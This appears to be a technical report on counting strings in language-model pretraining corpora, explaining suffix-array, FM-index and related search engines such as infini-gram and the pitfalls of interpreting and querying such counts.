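# Counting how often text occurs in a language model's pretraining data: suffix-array search and the reliability of its lower bounds

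## What a corpus count measures

A corpus count is the number of times a string of text occurs in a corpus, a large fixed collection of text. This report covers the corpora that developers use to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants. Several developers have published their corpora, and free search engines such as infini-gram can count almost any string in them within a fraction of a second.

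Researchers want these counts because a language model's behaviour comes from training on text, which makes the text a natural place to look for its causes. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched corpora for questions from standard tests, since a model trained on a question may answer it without the ability being tested. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted phrases in which an AI system denies being conscious, to find which stage of training introduces them. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted copies of sentences from famous novels to find how many copies it takes before a model shows any trace of them. Each study used a count that measures only the text to help answer a question about a model.

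### Training text and its units

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the network to predict each next token in an enormous amount of text. Before this, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example dialogues and judgments about which of two answers is better. Šekrst puts the example dialogues at about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for pretraining. Liu (2025), in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, places a third stage, mid-training, between the two, and focuses on pretraining because it uses by far the most data.

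Open pretraining corpora now typically hold 3 to 15 trillion tokens. Liu notes that most of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with about a petabyte of text. Developers add code, scientific papers, books, news, forum posts, encyclopedias and, lately, text written by other models. Only the developers of what Liu calls fully open models release all of this data. Many others publish a model's weights (the numbers set by training) but not the data, and the makers of the most advanced models publish neither. Researchers can therefore count text directly in the training data of only a small, mostly academic group of models.

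An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. The tokenizer that infini-gram uses for most of its corpora splits "University of Washington" into three tokens, so the phrase is a 3-gram in those corpora. A rarer three-word name could be seven or eight tokens long.

### The corpora that people can search

The infini-gram documentation gives exact totals for each corpus its public service covers. The last column below, computed from those totals, shows the relative frequency that a raw count of 1,000 hits represents in each corpus.

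| Corpus | Documents | Tokens | 1,000 hits, per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (training split) | 364,868,892 | 198,079,554,945 | 5.05 |
| The Pile (training split) | 210,607,728 | 383,299,322,520 | 2.61 |
| RedPajama | 931,361,530 | 1,385,942,948,192 | 0.72 |
| Dolma 1.7 | 3,403,336,408 | 2,604,642,372,173 | 0.38 |
| DCLM-baseline | 2,948,096,911 | 4,341,627,197,578 | 0.23 |
| OLMo-mix-1124 | 3,081,440,534 | 4,575,475,702,047 | 0.22 |

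Two of these corpora, the Pile and OLMo-mix, appear throughout the research because each was used to train a family of fully open models. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, and the Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo 2 models on OLMo-mix. C4 was used to train Google's T5, and RedPajama is an open imitation of the training data of Meta's first LLaMA.

The token totals apply only to the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2. For both the Pile and C4, Elazar and colleagues counted the same number of documents as infini-gram, but they split the text into tokens by a different rule and got 286 billion tokens for the Pile and 154 billion for C4. The infini-gram totals are 34 per cent higher for the Pile and 29 per cent higher for C4.

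More text has become searchable since then. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second engine, which uses a compressed index to search 83 terabytes of text, including the Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. An index is a data structure, built once, that lets a program find strings without reading the whole corpus. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) covers FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and also finds wordings close to the query. Infini-News does the same kind of exact counting as infini-gram for CC-News, a collection of news articles.

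The infini-gram list stops at the OLMo 2 generation, so its notable gap is Dolma 3, the corpus behind the newer Olmo 3 models. According to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean, OlmoTrace, a tool that matches a model's output against its training text, works with Olmo 3. But OlmoTrace starts from text the model has written, so it does not replace a public counting service. For short strings, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) now provide an alternative in *The COUNT*. They counted all n-grams of up to six tokens in the full Dolma 3 pretraining corpus and released n-gram counts in October 2026.

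### Occurrences, documents and rates

Infini-gram counts the positions in the corpus where a string begins, so one document can contribute many occurrences. Elazar and colleagues found that a string of ten question marks occurs 9 million times in C4. A single row of thirty question marks contains that string 21 times, because it can start at 21 positions in the row, so the 9 million occurrences may come from far fewer pages. Longer documents also have room for more occurrences, and the longest document in the Pile, an encyclopedia of the social sciences, has 28 million tokens by Elazar and colleagues' count.

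The number of times a string occurs does not determine its document frequency, which is the number of documents that contain it. To count articles on Infini-News, a user has to go through every page of results and merge the hits that fall in the same article. A document count also does not give the number of different texts, since a sentence found in 200 documents could come from 200 writers or from one page that was copied 199 times. More than 60 per cent of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, partly because its makers deliberately included some sources several times. In RedPajama, about half are duplicates.

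To compare corpora of different sizes, researchers divide the count by the size of the corpus. The infini-gram documentation uses "University of Washington" as its sample query, and the engine finds it 2,349,754 times in RedPajama. The rate per billion tokens is

2,349,754 ÷ 1,385,942,948,192 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 1,695.

The phrase begins at about one token position in 590,000. It occurs 2,349,754 times, so at most that many of RedPajama's 931 million documents, or 0.25 per cent, can contain it. The share is lower if some documents name the university more than once.

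The denominator has to come from the same index as the count. Elazar and colleagues count 1.02 trillion tokens in RedPajama with their own tokenizer, and dividing by that total would raise the university's rate from 1,695 to 2,295 even though its count is the same.

Comparing corpora by raw count can also give a different result from comparing them by rate. Nik Khah looked up a sentence from the middle of *Moby-Dick* and found about a hundred copies in OLMo-mix and about ten in the Pile. But OLMo-mix is twelve times the size of the Pile, so the rates are nearly equal, at 0.022 and 0.026 per billion tokens. A sentence from the Sherlock Holmes stories had five copies in OLMo-mix and fourteen in the Pile, so the counts differ by a factor of less than three, but the rates differ by a factor of about thirty-three. The rate is the relevant figure for how common a phrase is in a kind of text, while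 the number of copies is relevant to how often a model could have encountered the sentence in training.

A rate can also use the count of a shorter phrase as its denominator, instead of the size of the corpus. For example, dividing the count of "natural language processing" by the count of "natural language" gives the share of occurrences of "natural language" that are followed by "processing". *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) uses ratios of this kind to measure how often each possible next token follows a given context in the Pile, and compares them with the behaviour of the Pythia models.

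### Four quantities under one number

The phrase "how often the model saw it" covers four different things, which the *Moby-Dick* sentence can illustrate. The first is the exact-match count, the number of positions in OLMo-mix where exactly this sequence of tokens begins, which is about a hundred. That number depends on the string, the tokenizer and the index.

A reader who asks about the sentence usually means the pattern, which is the set of all the wordings that a claim is about. Editions may differ in where they break lines or in whether they use curly or straight quotation marks. Each variant is a different sequence of tokens, and a query for one does not count the others. Spelling has the same effect. *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (Franz and Brants, 2006) prints entries from Google's tables of word sequences, including "serve as the indispensable" with a count of 111 and "serve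 as the indispensible" with 40. The phrase, however it is spelled, therefore has a count of at least 151. For a fact or an opinion the pattern is larger still, since people can put it in any number of ways. The count of one wording is then a lower bound on the count of the pattern, provided that every hit really is an instance of what the researcher means.

Exposure is the number of times a model processed the text during training. Training on a corpus twice doubles every exposure without changing the counts, and stopping halfway leaves some copies unprocessed. Developers also train on text outside the indexed corpus. All three OLMo 2 models in Nik Khah's study finished pretraining with a short stage on a separate mix of data that the OLMo-mix index does not cover. Pythia's developers made the order of its training data reproducible, so researchers can work out which passages a Pythia model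 had processed by any given point. Most models have nothing comparable, so their exposure has to be inferred from the count.

The last of the four is the effect on the model, which can range from word-for-word recall to slightly better prediction to no measurable effect. Sentences from the middle of novels, like the *Moby-Dick* sentence, have tens or hundreds of copies in the training text, yet at those numbers Nik Khah found at most a faint trace of exposure in five models with 1 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

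Every inference from a corpus count to a model goes from the string to the pattern, from the pattern to the model's exposure to it, and from exposure to effect. Each step needs its own evidence, and a precise count doesn't provide that evidence. The search engine may count a string exactly even though the string accounts for only a tenth of the pattern's occurrences and the corpus only partly overlaps with the model's training data.

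### From printed tables to search on request

Counting word sequences is older than neural language models. An n-gram language model predicts the next word purely from counts, by the ratio described above, and engineers used such models for translation, speech recognition and spelling correction. Bigger tables of counts made these models work better. Franz and Brants, both at Google, processed 1.02 trillion words of web text and published counts for the 1.18 billion five-word sequences that appeared at least 40 times. A year later, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) reported models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, with up to 300 billion n-grams.

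A table of this kind omits rare sequences, which are often the ones a researcher wants to study. It is also limited to short sequences, because its size grows almost exponentially with n, making a table of whole sentences infeasible. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a full 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes.

The reason for counting changed when neural networks became the dominant language models. The corpora were now training data for models whose behaviour nobody could read off a table, and the makers of these corpora often published them with little description of their contents. In 2023, Elazar and colleagues set out to describe ten corpora, totalling more than 35 terabytes, with a toolkit that ran sixteen analyses. The toolkit combined two methods. The first was a pass over the entire corpus to tally things such as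 document lengths, duplicates and the most frequent n-grams. Its counts of long n-grams were approximate because the program saved memory by storing a short code in place of each sequence, and two sequences could end up with the same code. The second method used a commercial tool to build a conventional search index, which returned the documents that contain a query. Liu judges this tool too expensive for the largest corpora.

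Infini-gram, released in 2024, uses a suffix array instead of a table of counts. The suffix array is a sorted list of every position in the corpus, and the engine computes a string's count only when someone requests it. The string can be any length and may occur only once in the corpus. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens and found that each count took under 20 milliseconds on average. They estimate that a table with the same information would need at least 2 quadrillion entries. By October 2025, the public service had answered more than 800 million queries, according to Liu.

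Fixed tables are still used. Magnusson and colleagues built one into a language model, which looks up the tokens that most often follow the last few and takes the result as an extra input. A standard model needs 46 to 89 per cent more computation to predict text equally well. Their largest table takes up 797 gigabytes and, like Google's, leaves out rare sequences. Omitting them is reasonable for prediction, but a researcher who wants to know whether the corpus contains a particular fifteen-word sentence still has to search for it.

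## How a suffix array counts any string

The simplest way to count a phrase is to read the whole corpus and note each match. That works for a novel, but RedPajama has 1.4 trillion tokens, and a program would have to read all of them again for every new phrase. A suffix array avoids the repeated reading. A program sorts the positions in the corpus once, which takes a long time, and can then count any phrase by looking at a few dozen of them.

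### Sorting six letters

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the string "aabaca", in which each letter can stand for a token. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, so a string of six letters has six suffixes. Counting positions from 0, suffix 0 is "aabaca", suffix 1 is "abaca", suffix 2 is "baca", suffix 3 is "aca", suffix 4 is "ca" and suffix 5 is "a". Alphabetical order, which puts a short string before any longer one that begins with it, gives this list:

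| Rank | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | a |
| 1 | 0 | aabaca |
| 2 | 1 | abaca |
| 3 | 3 | aca |
| 4 | 2 | baca |
| 5 | 4 | ca |

The suffix array is the middle column, [5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4]. It holds only starting positions. To read a suffix, a program reads the original string from that suffix's starting position onward.

Wherever a string occurs, a suffix begins with it. For example, "aba" occurs at position 1, and suffix 1 is "abaca". Counting a string therefore means counting the suffixes that begin with it. Sorting puts these suffixes next to each other, as a dictionary does with words that begin with "micro", so the program only has to find the first and last of them. For "a", the first matching rank is 0 and the last is 3, so the count is 3 − 0 + 1 = 4. For "aba", the first and last matching ranks are both 2, so the count is 1.

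### Forty steps for a trillion tokens

Binary search finds where a block begins and ends without reading the whole list. To find where the block for "aba" begins, the program first reads the entry near the middle, "aca" at rank 3. This comes after "aba" alphabetically, so the block must begin at rank 3 or earlier. The program then reads "aabaca" at rank 1, which comes before "aba", so it rules out ranks 0 and 1. The entry at rank 2 is "abaca", which starts with "aba", so the block begins there. A second binary search finds where the block ends. For a string that does not occur, such as "abc", both searches end at the same point, between "abaca" and "aca", so the count is 0.

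Each step halves the number of ranks that remain. Since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion, a search through the 1.4 trillion positions of RedPajama takes about 40 steps, and a corpus twice as large would take one more. The count is exact even though the program reads very little of the data. It counted 2,349,754 occurrences of "University of Washington" by finding the two ends of their block in the suffix array, without visiting the occurrences in between.

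### Seven bytes per token

Infini-gram applies this method to token numbers instead of letters. Sorting by number works because any fixed order groups together suffixes that begin with the same tokens. Infini-gram stores each token's number in two bytes, which allow 65,536 values, and the Llama 2 tokenizer needs only 32,000 of them. The highest value marks the boundary between two documents. No ordinary query contains this marker, so a match cannot run from one document into the next. A tokenizer with more than 65,536 entries, such as Dolma 3's own with 100,278, would need more than two bytes per token.

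Each entry in the suffix array is a five-byte pointer to a place in the token file. The token itself takes two more bytes, so each token in the corpus needs seven, or about 9.7 terabytes in total for RedPajama and 32 terabytes for OLMo-mix. Five bytes can number about 1.1 trillion places. Because the pointers count bytes and each token takes two, one array can cover at most about 550 billion tokens. Infini-gram's guide *Indexing Custom Datasets* gives the same limit.

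Larger corpora have to be cut into shards, each with its own suffix array. Memory is another reason for this, because sorting jumps back and forth through the token file and so needs the whole file in memory. RedPajama's 2.8 terabytes of tokens would not fit into the 1 tebibyte of memory on the machine that Liu and colleagues used. They cut the corpus into eight shards for their speed tests. To answer a query, the engine counts the string in every shard and adds up the results. The sum is exact as long as each document is in only one shard.

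Counts from different corpora can be added in the same way if the tokenizer is the same and the corpora do not overlap. Part of RedPajama comes from C4, and Liu and colleagues list that part with 364,868,892 documents, the same number as C4. Adding a phrase's count in C4 to its count in RedPajama would therefore count its occurrences in C4 twice. Subtracting the C4 count from the RedPajama count gives the count in the rest of RedPajama.

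Building the index for RedPajama took about 48 hours on one machine with 128 processors. Copied text slows the sorting because the program has to read to the end of a copied passage to find where two copies differ. Xu and colleagues, whose engine also starts by sorting suffixes, needed 11.6 hours for this stage on 653 gigabytes of the Pile and 8.2 hours on 667 gigabytes of DCLM-baseline. They attribute the difference to the many duplicates in the Pile.

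### Searching from disk

An index of ten terabytes is too large for the memory of most machines, so infini-gram keeps it on a solid-state disk and reads only the parts that a search needs. A machine with eight processor cores and no graphics processor is enough. However, each step of a binary search reads from a different part of the disk, which takes roughly a thousand times as long as reading from memory.

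Liu and colleagues shorten the wait by searching the shards in parallel and looking for both ends of a block at once. The engine also gives the operating system advance notice of the places it will probably need next, which alone makes queries about five times faster. With these changes, counting a phrase of two or more tokens in RedPajama takes 18 to 20 milliseconds on average. An example query in infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the manual for programs that use the public service, took 0.73 milliseconds in the engine, perhaps because the relevant parts of the index were still in memory.

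A researcher can count a whole page of text almost as quickly as a two-word phrase. A computer reads from disk in blocks of about 4,000 bytes, and a passage of 1,000 tokens takes up 2,000 bytes, so comparing it with the text at any one position seldom needs more than one or two reads.

The search also gives the location of every match, because the block it finds consists of pointers into the text. To show the document around a match, the engine follows the pointer and uses a separate file to look up where the document begins and ends. Without this file, the engine would have to read outwards in both directions until it reached a boundary marker, and some documents are 20 million tokens long. Another file holds details such as each document's source and web address.

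Users of the public service retrieve documents in two requests. The first returns the range of matching ranks in each shard, and the second returns the document at one chosen rank. Ranks are sorted, so neighbouring matches tend to continue the same way after the phrase. A user who reads only the first twenty matches for "University of Washington" might see copies of a single press release and conclude that the phrase comes mostly from press releases. Picking ranks at random, from each shard in proportion to its number of matches, gives a fairer sample.

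### Why nobody stores every count in advance

A table with the count of every n-gram would answer any query in one lookup, but it would have far too many entries. Even "aabaca" contains 18 different substrings, while its suffix array has six entries. A document of *m* tokens contains *m*(*m* + 1)/2 n-grams, or about half the square of its length, if every occurrence is counted separately. This is how Liu and colleagues arrive at their figure of 2 quadrillion entries for their combined corpora, which have *N* = 5 trillion tokens in *D* = 6 billion documents:

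sum of ½*m*² over all documents ≥ *N*² ÷ 2*D* = (5 × 10¹²)² ÷ (2 × 6 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁵.

The sum is smallest when all documents have the same length. Real documents vary widely in length, which makes the sum larger. A single document of 20 million tokens adds 2 × 10¹⁴, a tenth of the estimated total. But the inequality applies to occurrences, whereas a table would have one entry for each distinct n-gram, and copied pages repeat the same n-grams. The "at least 2 quadrillion unique n-grams" that Liu and colleagues give is therefore a good estimate but not a strict lower bound. Even if only one in a hundred of these n-grams were distinct, the table would still need 20 trillion entries, four times as many as the suffix arrays.

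Practical tables are therefore selective. The largest one that Magnusson and colleagues built from Dolma 3 covers histories of one to six tokens, where a history is the tokens that come before the next one. It includes only histories that occur at least 265 times in the corpus, and it omits sequences of four to six tokens that occur fewer than seven times. For each history, the table lists the 32 most frequent next tokens, each with a score instead of a count. The score is based on the ratio of two counts and rounded to one of 256 levels.

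For research on the corpus itself, the n-gram counts that Magnusson and colleagues released are more useful than this table. They give the frequency of short phrases and an upper limit for longer ones, because a sentence cannot occur more often than the rarest six-token sequence in it. If that sequence occurs 40 times, the sentence occurs at most 40 times and possibly never. But if a table leaves out rare sequences, a missing entry does not mean the count is zero, and no table of this kind can show which documents contain a sequence.

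### The FM-index: a smaller index and slower answers

Infini-gram mini, the engine for the newer Common Crawl snapshots, saves space with an FM-index, which doesn't need most of the suffix array or a separate copy of the text. Xu and colleagues borrowed it from bioinformatics, where researchers use it to search genomes.

The construction starts from the same sorted list. The program first adds an end marker, "$", which sorts before every letter, and then notes the letter that stands just before each suffix in the text:

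| Rank | Starting position | Suffix | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | $ | a |
| 1 | 5 | a$ | c |
| 2 | 0 | aabaca$ | $ |
| 3 | 1 | abaca$ | a |
| 4 | 3 | aca$ | b |
| 5 | 2 | baca$ | a |
| 6 | 4 | ca$ | a |

The last column, read from top to bottom, is "ac$abaa", which is the Burrows-Wheeler transform of the string. No character comes before the suffix that starts at position 0, so its entry in this column is the end marker, "$". The transform has the same letters as the original in a different order, and a program can rebuild the original from it.

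The transform also lets a program count a string by working backwards from its last letter. To count "ca", the program starts with "a". The suffixes that begin with "a" have ranks 1 to 4, and the letters before them are "c", "$", "a" and "b". Only one is "c", so "ca" occurs once.

To continue with a longer string such as "aca", the program needs to know which rank the suffix beginning with "ca" has. It can work this out by counting letters. Suppose the suffixes that begin with the current string occupy the ranks from *s* up to but not including *e*. After adding the letter *x* in front, the new range is

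*s*′ = *C*(*x*) + *Occ*(*x*, *s*) and *e*′ = *C*(*x*) + *Occ*(*x*, *e*),

where *C*(*x*) is the number of characters in the text that sort before *x*, and *Occ*(*x*, *i*) is the number of times *x* appears among the first *i* letters of the transform. For the step from "a" to "ca", *s* is 1 and *e* is 5. Six characters sort before "c", so *C*(c) is 6. There is no "c" in the first letter of the transform and one in the first five, so the new range goes from 6 up to but not including 7. It contains only rank 6, where the table indeed has "ca$". The letter before that suffix is "a", so "aca" also occurs once.

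Counting this way never uses the starting positions, so the index can leave most of them out. With a sampling rate of three, the index in the example would keep only the positions at ranks 0, 3 and 6. To find the position of "aca$", at rank 4, the program moves left through the text one letter at a time, using the same letter counts. The first step reaches "baca$" at rank 5, which has no stored position. The second reaches "abaca$" at rank 3, which has the stored position 1. The program moved two letters to the left, so "aca$" starts at 1 + 2 = 3.

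Infini-gram mini keeps every 32nd position, plus a sparser list of every 64th entry that helps it rebuild passages of text. It compresses the transform by giving frequent characters shorter codes, which reduces the average from eight bits per character to about 2.1. The compressed transform alone would be 0.26 times the size of the text, and the whole index, with the sampled positions, is 0.44 times the size. The text doesn't need to be stored separately, because the index can reproduce it.

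Xu and colleagues put infini-gram mini's index at 7 per cent of the size of an ordinary suffix array index, assuming that the ordinary index stores a five-byte pointer for every byte of text. The saving over infini-gram is smaller, a factor of four to five, because infini-gram needs a pointer only for every token, and a token in the Pile averages 3.4 bytes. At seven bytes per token, infini-gram's index of the Pile is 2.68 terabytes. Infini-gram mini's is 0.59 terabytes, or 22 per cent of that. For DCLM-baseline the share is 25 per cent.

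That still changes which corpora people can search. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 machine-days. They estimate that all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days, and at the same ratio the index would need about 440 terabytes of disk.

Backward search is slower, and the gap grows with the length of the query. It takes a step for every byte, while a binary search takes about as many steps for a long string as for a short one. The published measurements for the Pile, with two shards in each case, show the effect. The tests ran on different machines, so small differences between the columns mean little.

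| Length of query | infini-gram, length in tokens | infini-gram mini, length in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 ms | 4 ms |
| 2 | 13 ms | 15 ms |
| 5 | 14 ms | 61 ms |
| 10 | 13 ms | 106 ms |
| 100 | 13 ms | 696 ms |
| 1,000 | 14 ms | 4,808 ms |

In DCLM-baseline, which has 25 shards, a query of 1,000 bytes takes 25 seconds. Short phrases take much less time. The sample query in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* counts "University of Washington" in DCLM-baseline in 0.72 seconds, finding 3,202,538 occurrences. Showing documents is also slower than with infini-gram, because the engine has to rebuild the text character by character. Rebuilding 3,000 characters takes 1.9 seconds for the Pile and 4.5 seconds for DCLM-baseline.

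Infini-gram mini's index is impractical for finding two phrases near each other, because the engine would have to compute the position of every match of both phrases, taking up to 32 steps per match. Infini-gram stores all the positions on disk, so it can handle such queries. Infini-gram mini also searches raw bytes instead of tokens, so the two engines can give different counts for the same string in the same corpus.

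### One disk read per lookup

*SoftMatcha 2* instead uses more disk space to gain speed. An ordinary suffix array holds pointers, so the program has to fetch an entry, then the text it points to, about 40 times per search. *SoftMatcha 2* stores short pieces of the text itself in sorted order and keeps a small selection of them in memory to guide the search.

With pieces of up to two letters, the string "aabaca" gives the sorted list "a", "aa", "ab", "ac", "ba", "ca". Suppose the program keeps every third piece, "a" and "ac", in memory. To look up "ba", it first compares it with these two. "ba" comes after "ac", so it must be in the block "ac", "ba", "ca". The program loads this block from disk in a single read and finds "ba" in the middle. The real system uses pieces of 12 tokens and keeps one in every 128 to 256 in memory.

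Storing 12 tokens for every position takes far more space than storing a pointer. For FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, the sorted pieces alone would take up 40 terabytes. Identical pieces are next to each other in the list, so the program can store them once with a count, which reduces the 40 terabytes to 5.6. The complete index, including the text, takes up 21.6 terabytes, compared with 9.9 for infini-gram's index of the same corpus, which leaves out the raw text. The complete index took 53.8 hours to build, compared with 61.2 hours for infini-gram's on the same kind of machine.

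The tests used 400 short queries written by Google's Gemini model. In FineWeb-Edu, 95 per cent of exact lookups took at most 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11.05 milliseconds for infini-gram, 33 times as long. In this test, the machine could keep recently read parts of the index in memory between queries. In a smaller test on 8.6 billion tokens, the machine cleared its memory before each query, and the figures were 0.87 and 8.65 milliseconds, a tenfold difference.

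A difference of ten milliseconds matters for soft matching, the main purpose of *SoftMatcha 2*, because a search for similar wordings has to look up many candidate phrases. Someone typing in a single query wouldn't notice it. Unlike infini-gram, *SoftMatcha 2* can look up at most 12 tokens at a time. A fifteen-word sentence would have to be cut into overlapping pieces, and their counts give only an upper bound on how often the sentence occurs.

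Newer work also speeds up the ordinary suffix array. *Cascade* (2026) uses graphics processors to build suffix arrays for corpora that do not fit into memory. On a sample of Dolma, its median query rate was about 33 times that of infini-gram. The advantage shrank as queries got longer, to about double for the longest ones.

### Predicting the next token from two counts

Fast counting of strings of any length makes a new kind of n-gram model possible, which Liu and colleagues call the ∞-gram model. An ordinary 5-gram model looks only at the last four tokens before the one it predicts. The ∞-gram model uses as much of the preceding text as the corpus contains. If *s* is the longest ending of that text which occurs anywhere in the corpus, the probability that the token *w* comes next is

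*P*∞(*w* | preceding text) = count(*s* followed by *w*) ÷ count(*s*).

For example, if the preceding text is "I love natural language", and the corpus contains "natural language" but not "love natural language", then *s* is "natural language". If an ending occurs in the corpus, every shorter ending does too, so the engine can find *s* with a few well-chosen counts instead of counting every ending. Computing a probability takes 135 milliseconds on average in RedPajama. Liu and colleagues tested the model on text held back from the Pile, after removing training documents that overlapped too much with it. The model gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. When *s* was at least 15 tokens long, the model did so in more than 75 per cent of cases. These probabilities describe the corpus and involve no neural network.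 A probability of 1 can rest on a single occurrence of *s*, followed by *w*, so it helps that infini-gram returns both counts along with the probability.

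## Writing queries for prompts and patterns

An infini-gram count is exact for one sequence of tokens, but researchers usually ask about a phrase, a prompt or a fact. Turning such a question into queries takes several decisions, each of which can change the count. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) looked up 6,048 scientific papers by title and first author in an index of OLMo 2's training data. For the 134 most cited papers, the mean count was 661.23 when only the first word of the title was capitalized, as in "Attention is all you need", and 18.08 when every word was. In RedPajama, the means were 84.95 and 1.88.

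Each number covers a single spelling, so neither is the count of all mentions of a paper. Capitalising every word also puts "Of" and "The" in the middle of a title, which most publishers avoid, and this may explain part of the gap. Zhong and colleagues conclude that infini-gram counts are too sensitive to formatting to measure how common a paper is in training data. Their objection applies mainly to queries for one spelling, and adding up several spellings gives a steadier number. A group's mean can still depend on very few papers. One paper had 37,453 hits, 42 per cent of its group's total.

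### Token boundaries

Infini-gram converts a query into tokens and searches the corpus for the same tokens. For the query "a", an example from its documentation, it counts the token "▁a", where "▁" stands for a space, so it does not count the letter "a" inside "table".

Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word, so "the" with a preceding space and "the" without one are separate tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) deliberately counts them separately in Pythia's training data because it studies how the models process individual tokens. Someone who wants to know how common a phrase is, however, needs to count both forms.

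The engine's response to the query "University of Washington" lists the tokens it searched for, starting with "▁University", where "▁" stands for a space. The 2,349,754 hits in RedPajama therefore leave out places where the name directly follows an opening bracket, a quotation mark or a line break. To find those, a user can send token IDs instead of text, for example by tokenizing the name with a line break in front of it and deleting the tokens before "University".

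Token boundaries do not always coincide with word boundaries. If a tokenizer splits "Washingtonian" into "Washington" and "ian", a query that ends in "Washington" also matches the longer word. This is rare for common words, which usually have their own token, but it can inflate the count of an unusual name.

Infini-gram mini searches bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so a match can begin or end in the middle of a word. The query "art" matches "party", "start" and "article". Adding a space on each side excludes these words but also excludes "art" before a full stop. A single query without added spaces finds a phrase whether it follows a space, a bracket or a line break. According to the infini-gram mini documentation, queries are case-sensitive, and the service counts only single strings.

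Šekrst searched the pretraining corpora with infini-gram and the post-training data with a plain substring search, so some of the difference between the two stages could come from the search method. For example, if an assistant's reply opens with a denial of consciousness at the start of a line, the substring search finds it, but an ordinary infini-gram query misses it because no space precedes it.

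### Joining strings with AND and OR

A compound query joins several strings with AND and OR. Infini-gram applies OR before AND, the reverse of the usual convention in logic. The query "natural language processing OR artificial intelligence AND deep learning" therefore matches text where either of the first two phrases occurs near "deep learning".

Infini-gram's *Python Package*, a guide to running the engine locally, shows the difference with counts from the Pile's validation set. "Natural language processing" occurs 76 times, and the query "natural language processing OR artificial intelligence" returns 499. Adding "AND deep learning" to that query reduces the count to 19. Under the usual convention, the result would be at least 76, because every occurrence of "natural language processing" would count. A user who wants that reading has to run separate queries and combine the results.

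AND requires the strings to be near each other. By default, neighbouring clauses can be at most 100 tokens apart, where a clause is one string or several strings joined by OR. The user can set this limit to any distance up to 1,000 tokens. "Natural language processing AND deep learning" has 6 hits in the validation set at the default limit and 14 at 1,000 tokens. Counts from studies that use different limits are therefore not directly comparable, even if the strings and corpus are the same.

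The order of the strings does not matter, and one of the 6 hits has "deep learning" first. Two of the 6 are only 184 tokens apart, so they are almost certainly in the same document. If the text itself contains an operator, as the capitalized title "WAR AND PEACE" does, the service would treat it as a compound query unless the user sends it as a list of token numbers.

### When a compound count is an estimate

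For an AND query, the engine has to go through the matches of each clause and check which are close together, so it can't get the count from the two ends of a block in the suffix array alone. If a clause has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines a random sample of 50,000 and estimates the total from it. Users can raise this limit to 500,000 on the public service, and a private machine has no fixed limit.

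The guide's example is "this AND that" in the Pile's validation set, where "this" occurs 739,845 times and "that" 1,866,317 times:

| Limit per clause | Count | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 982,128 | approximate |
| 500,000 | 430,527 | approximate |
| 2,000,000 | 480,107 | exact |

The estimate is twice the exact count with the default limit and 10 per cent too low with the higher limit, so an approximate count is neither a lower bound nor an upper bound.

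An estimate can be zero even when the strings occur together. The infini-gram documentation gives "birds AND oil" as an example, although any large web corpus has many articles about oil spills and seabirds. Suppose "birds" has 5 million matches and "oil" has 20 million. Samples of 50,000 contain one in 100 of the first and one in 400 of the second. If the engine draws the samples independently, the chance that it samples both mentions in a passage with one of each is 1 in 40,000. If the corpus has 20,000 such passages, the engine would find 0.5 on average, and the chance of finding none is about 61 per cent. If it finds one and scales it up, the estimate is 40,000, twice the true number. Raising the limit to 500,000 raises the chance of sampling both mentions to 1 in 400, so the engine would find about 50 passages.

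A more specific phrase also helps, since "oil spill" has far fewer matches than "oil". If every clause stays below the limit, the count is exact for the chosen window. Running the engine privately removes the limit but requires a large download, and transferring RedPajama's index costs more than $800 at the quoted price of about $0.09 per gigabyte. The index of the validation set is free and fits on a laptop, so it is useful for testing queries.

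Every reply to a counting query has an "approx" field, which is false for an exact count and true for an estimate. It is always false for a single string. Infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024) dates compound counting to 8 May 2024 and the field to 6 June 2024, so compound counts made between those dates don't have the field.

### Listing spelling variants

A query with OR can count several spellings at once. Šekrst looked up each phrase with a capital and a lower-case first letter, and with a straight and a curly apostrophe if it had one, and added up the results. A phrase containing "don't" therefore has four variants.

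Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) automated this step for medical terms in *Counting Clues*. They counted how often diagnoses and symptoms occur near each other in Dolma and RedPajama, to test how well the counts predict the answers to 719 exam questions. Each question has five possible diagnoses and five symptoms, which makes up to 25 pairs per question and about 18,000 in total.

Their program writes each term as given, in lower case, and with a capital first letter. It then adds a copy of each form with a space in front and removes duplicates. This usually leaves four forms for a term like "muscle weakness", but can leave six for a name with a capital letter inside it, such as "Guillain-Barré syndrome". Jia and colleagues report that infini-gram accepts at most four strings in an OR clause, so six forms have to be split between two clauses.

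To count a single term, they add the results for the two clauses. For a pair, simple addition can count a passage twice, because an article may have "Guillain-Barré syndrome" in one spelling in its heading and in another in the text. If *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the two clauses for the diagnosis and *S* is the clause for the symptom, the count for the pair is

count(*D*₁ AND *S*) + count(*D*₂ AND *S*) − count(*D*₁ AND *D*₂ AND *S*).

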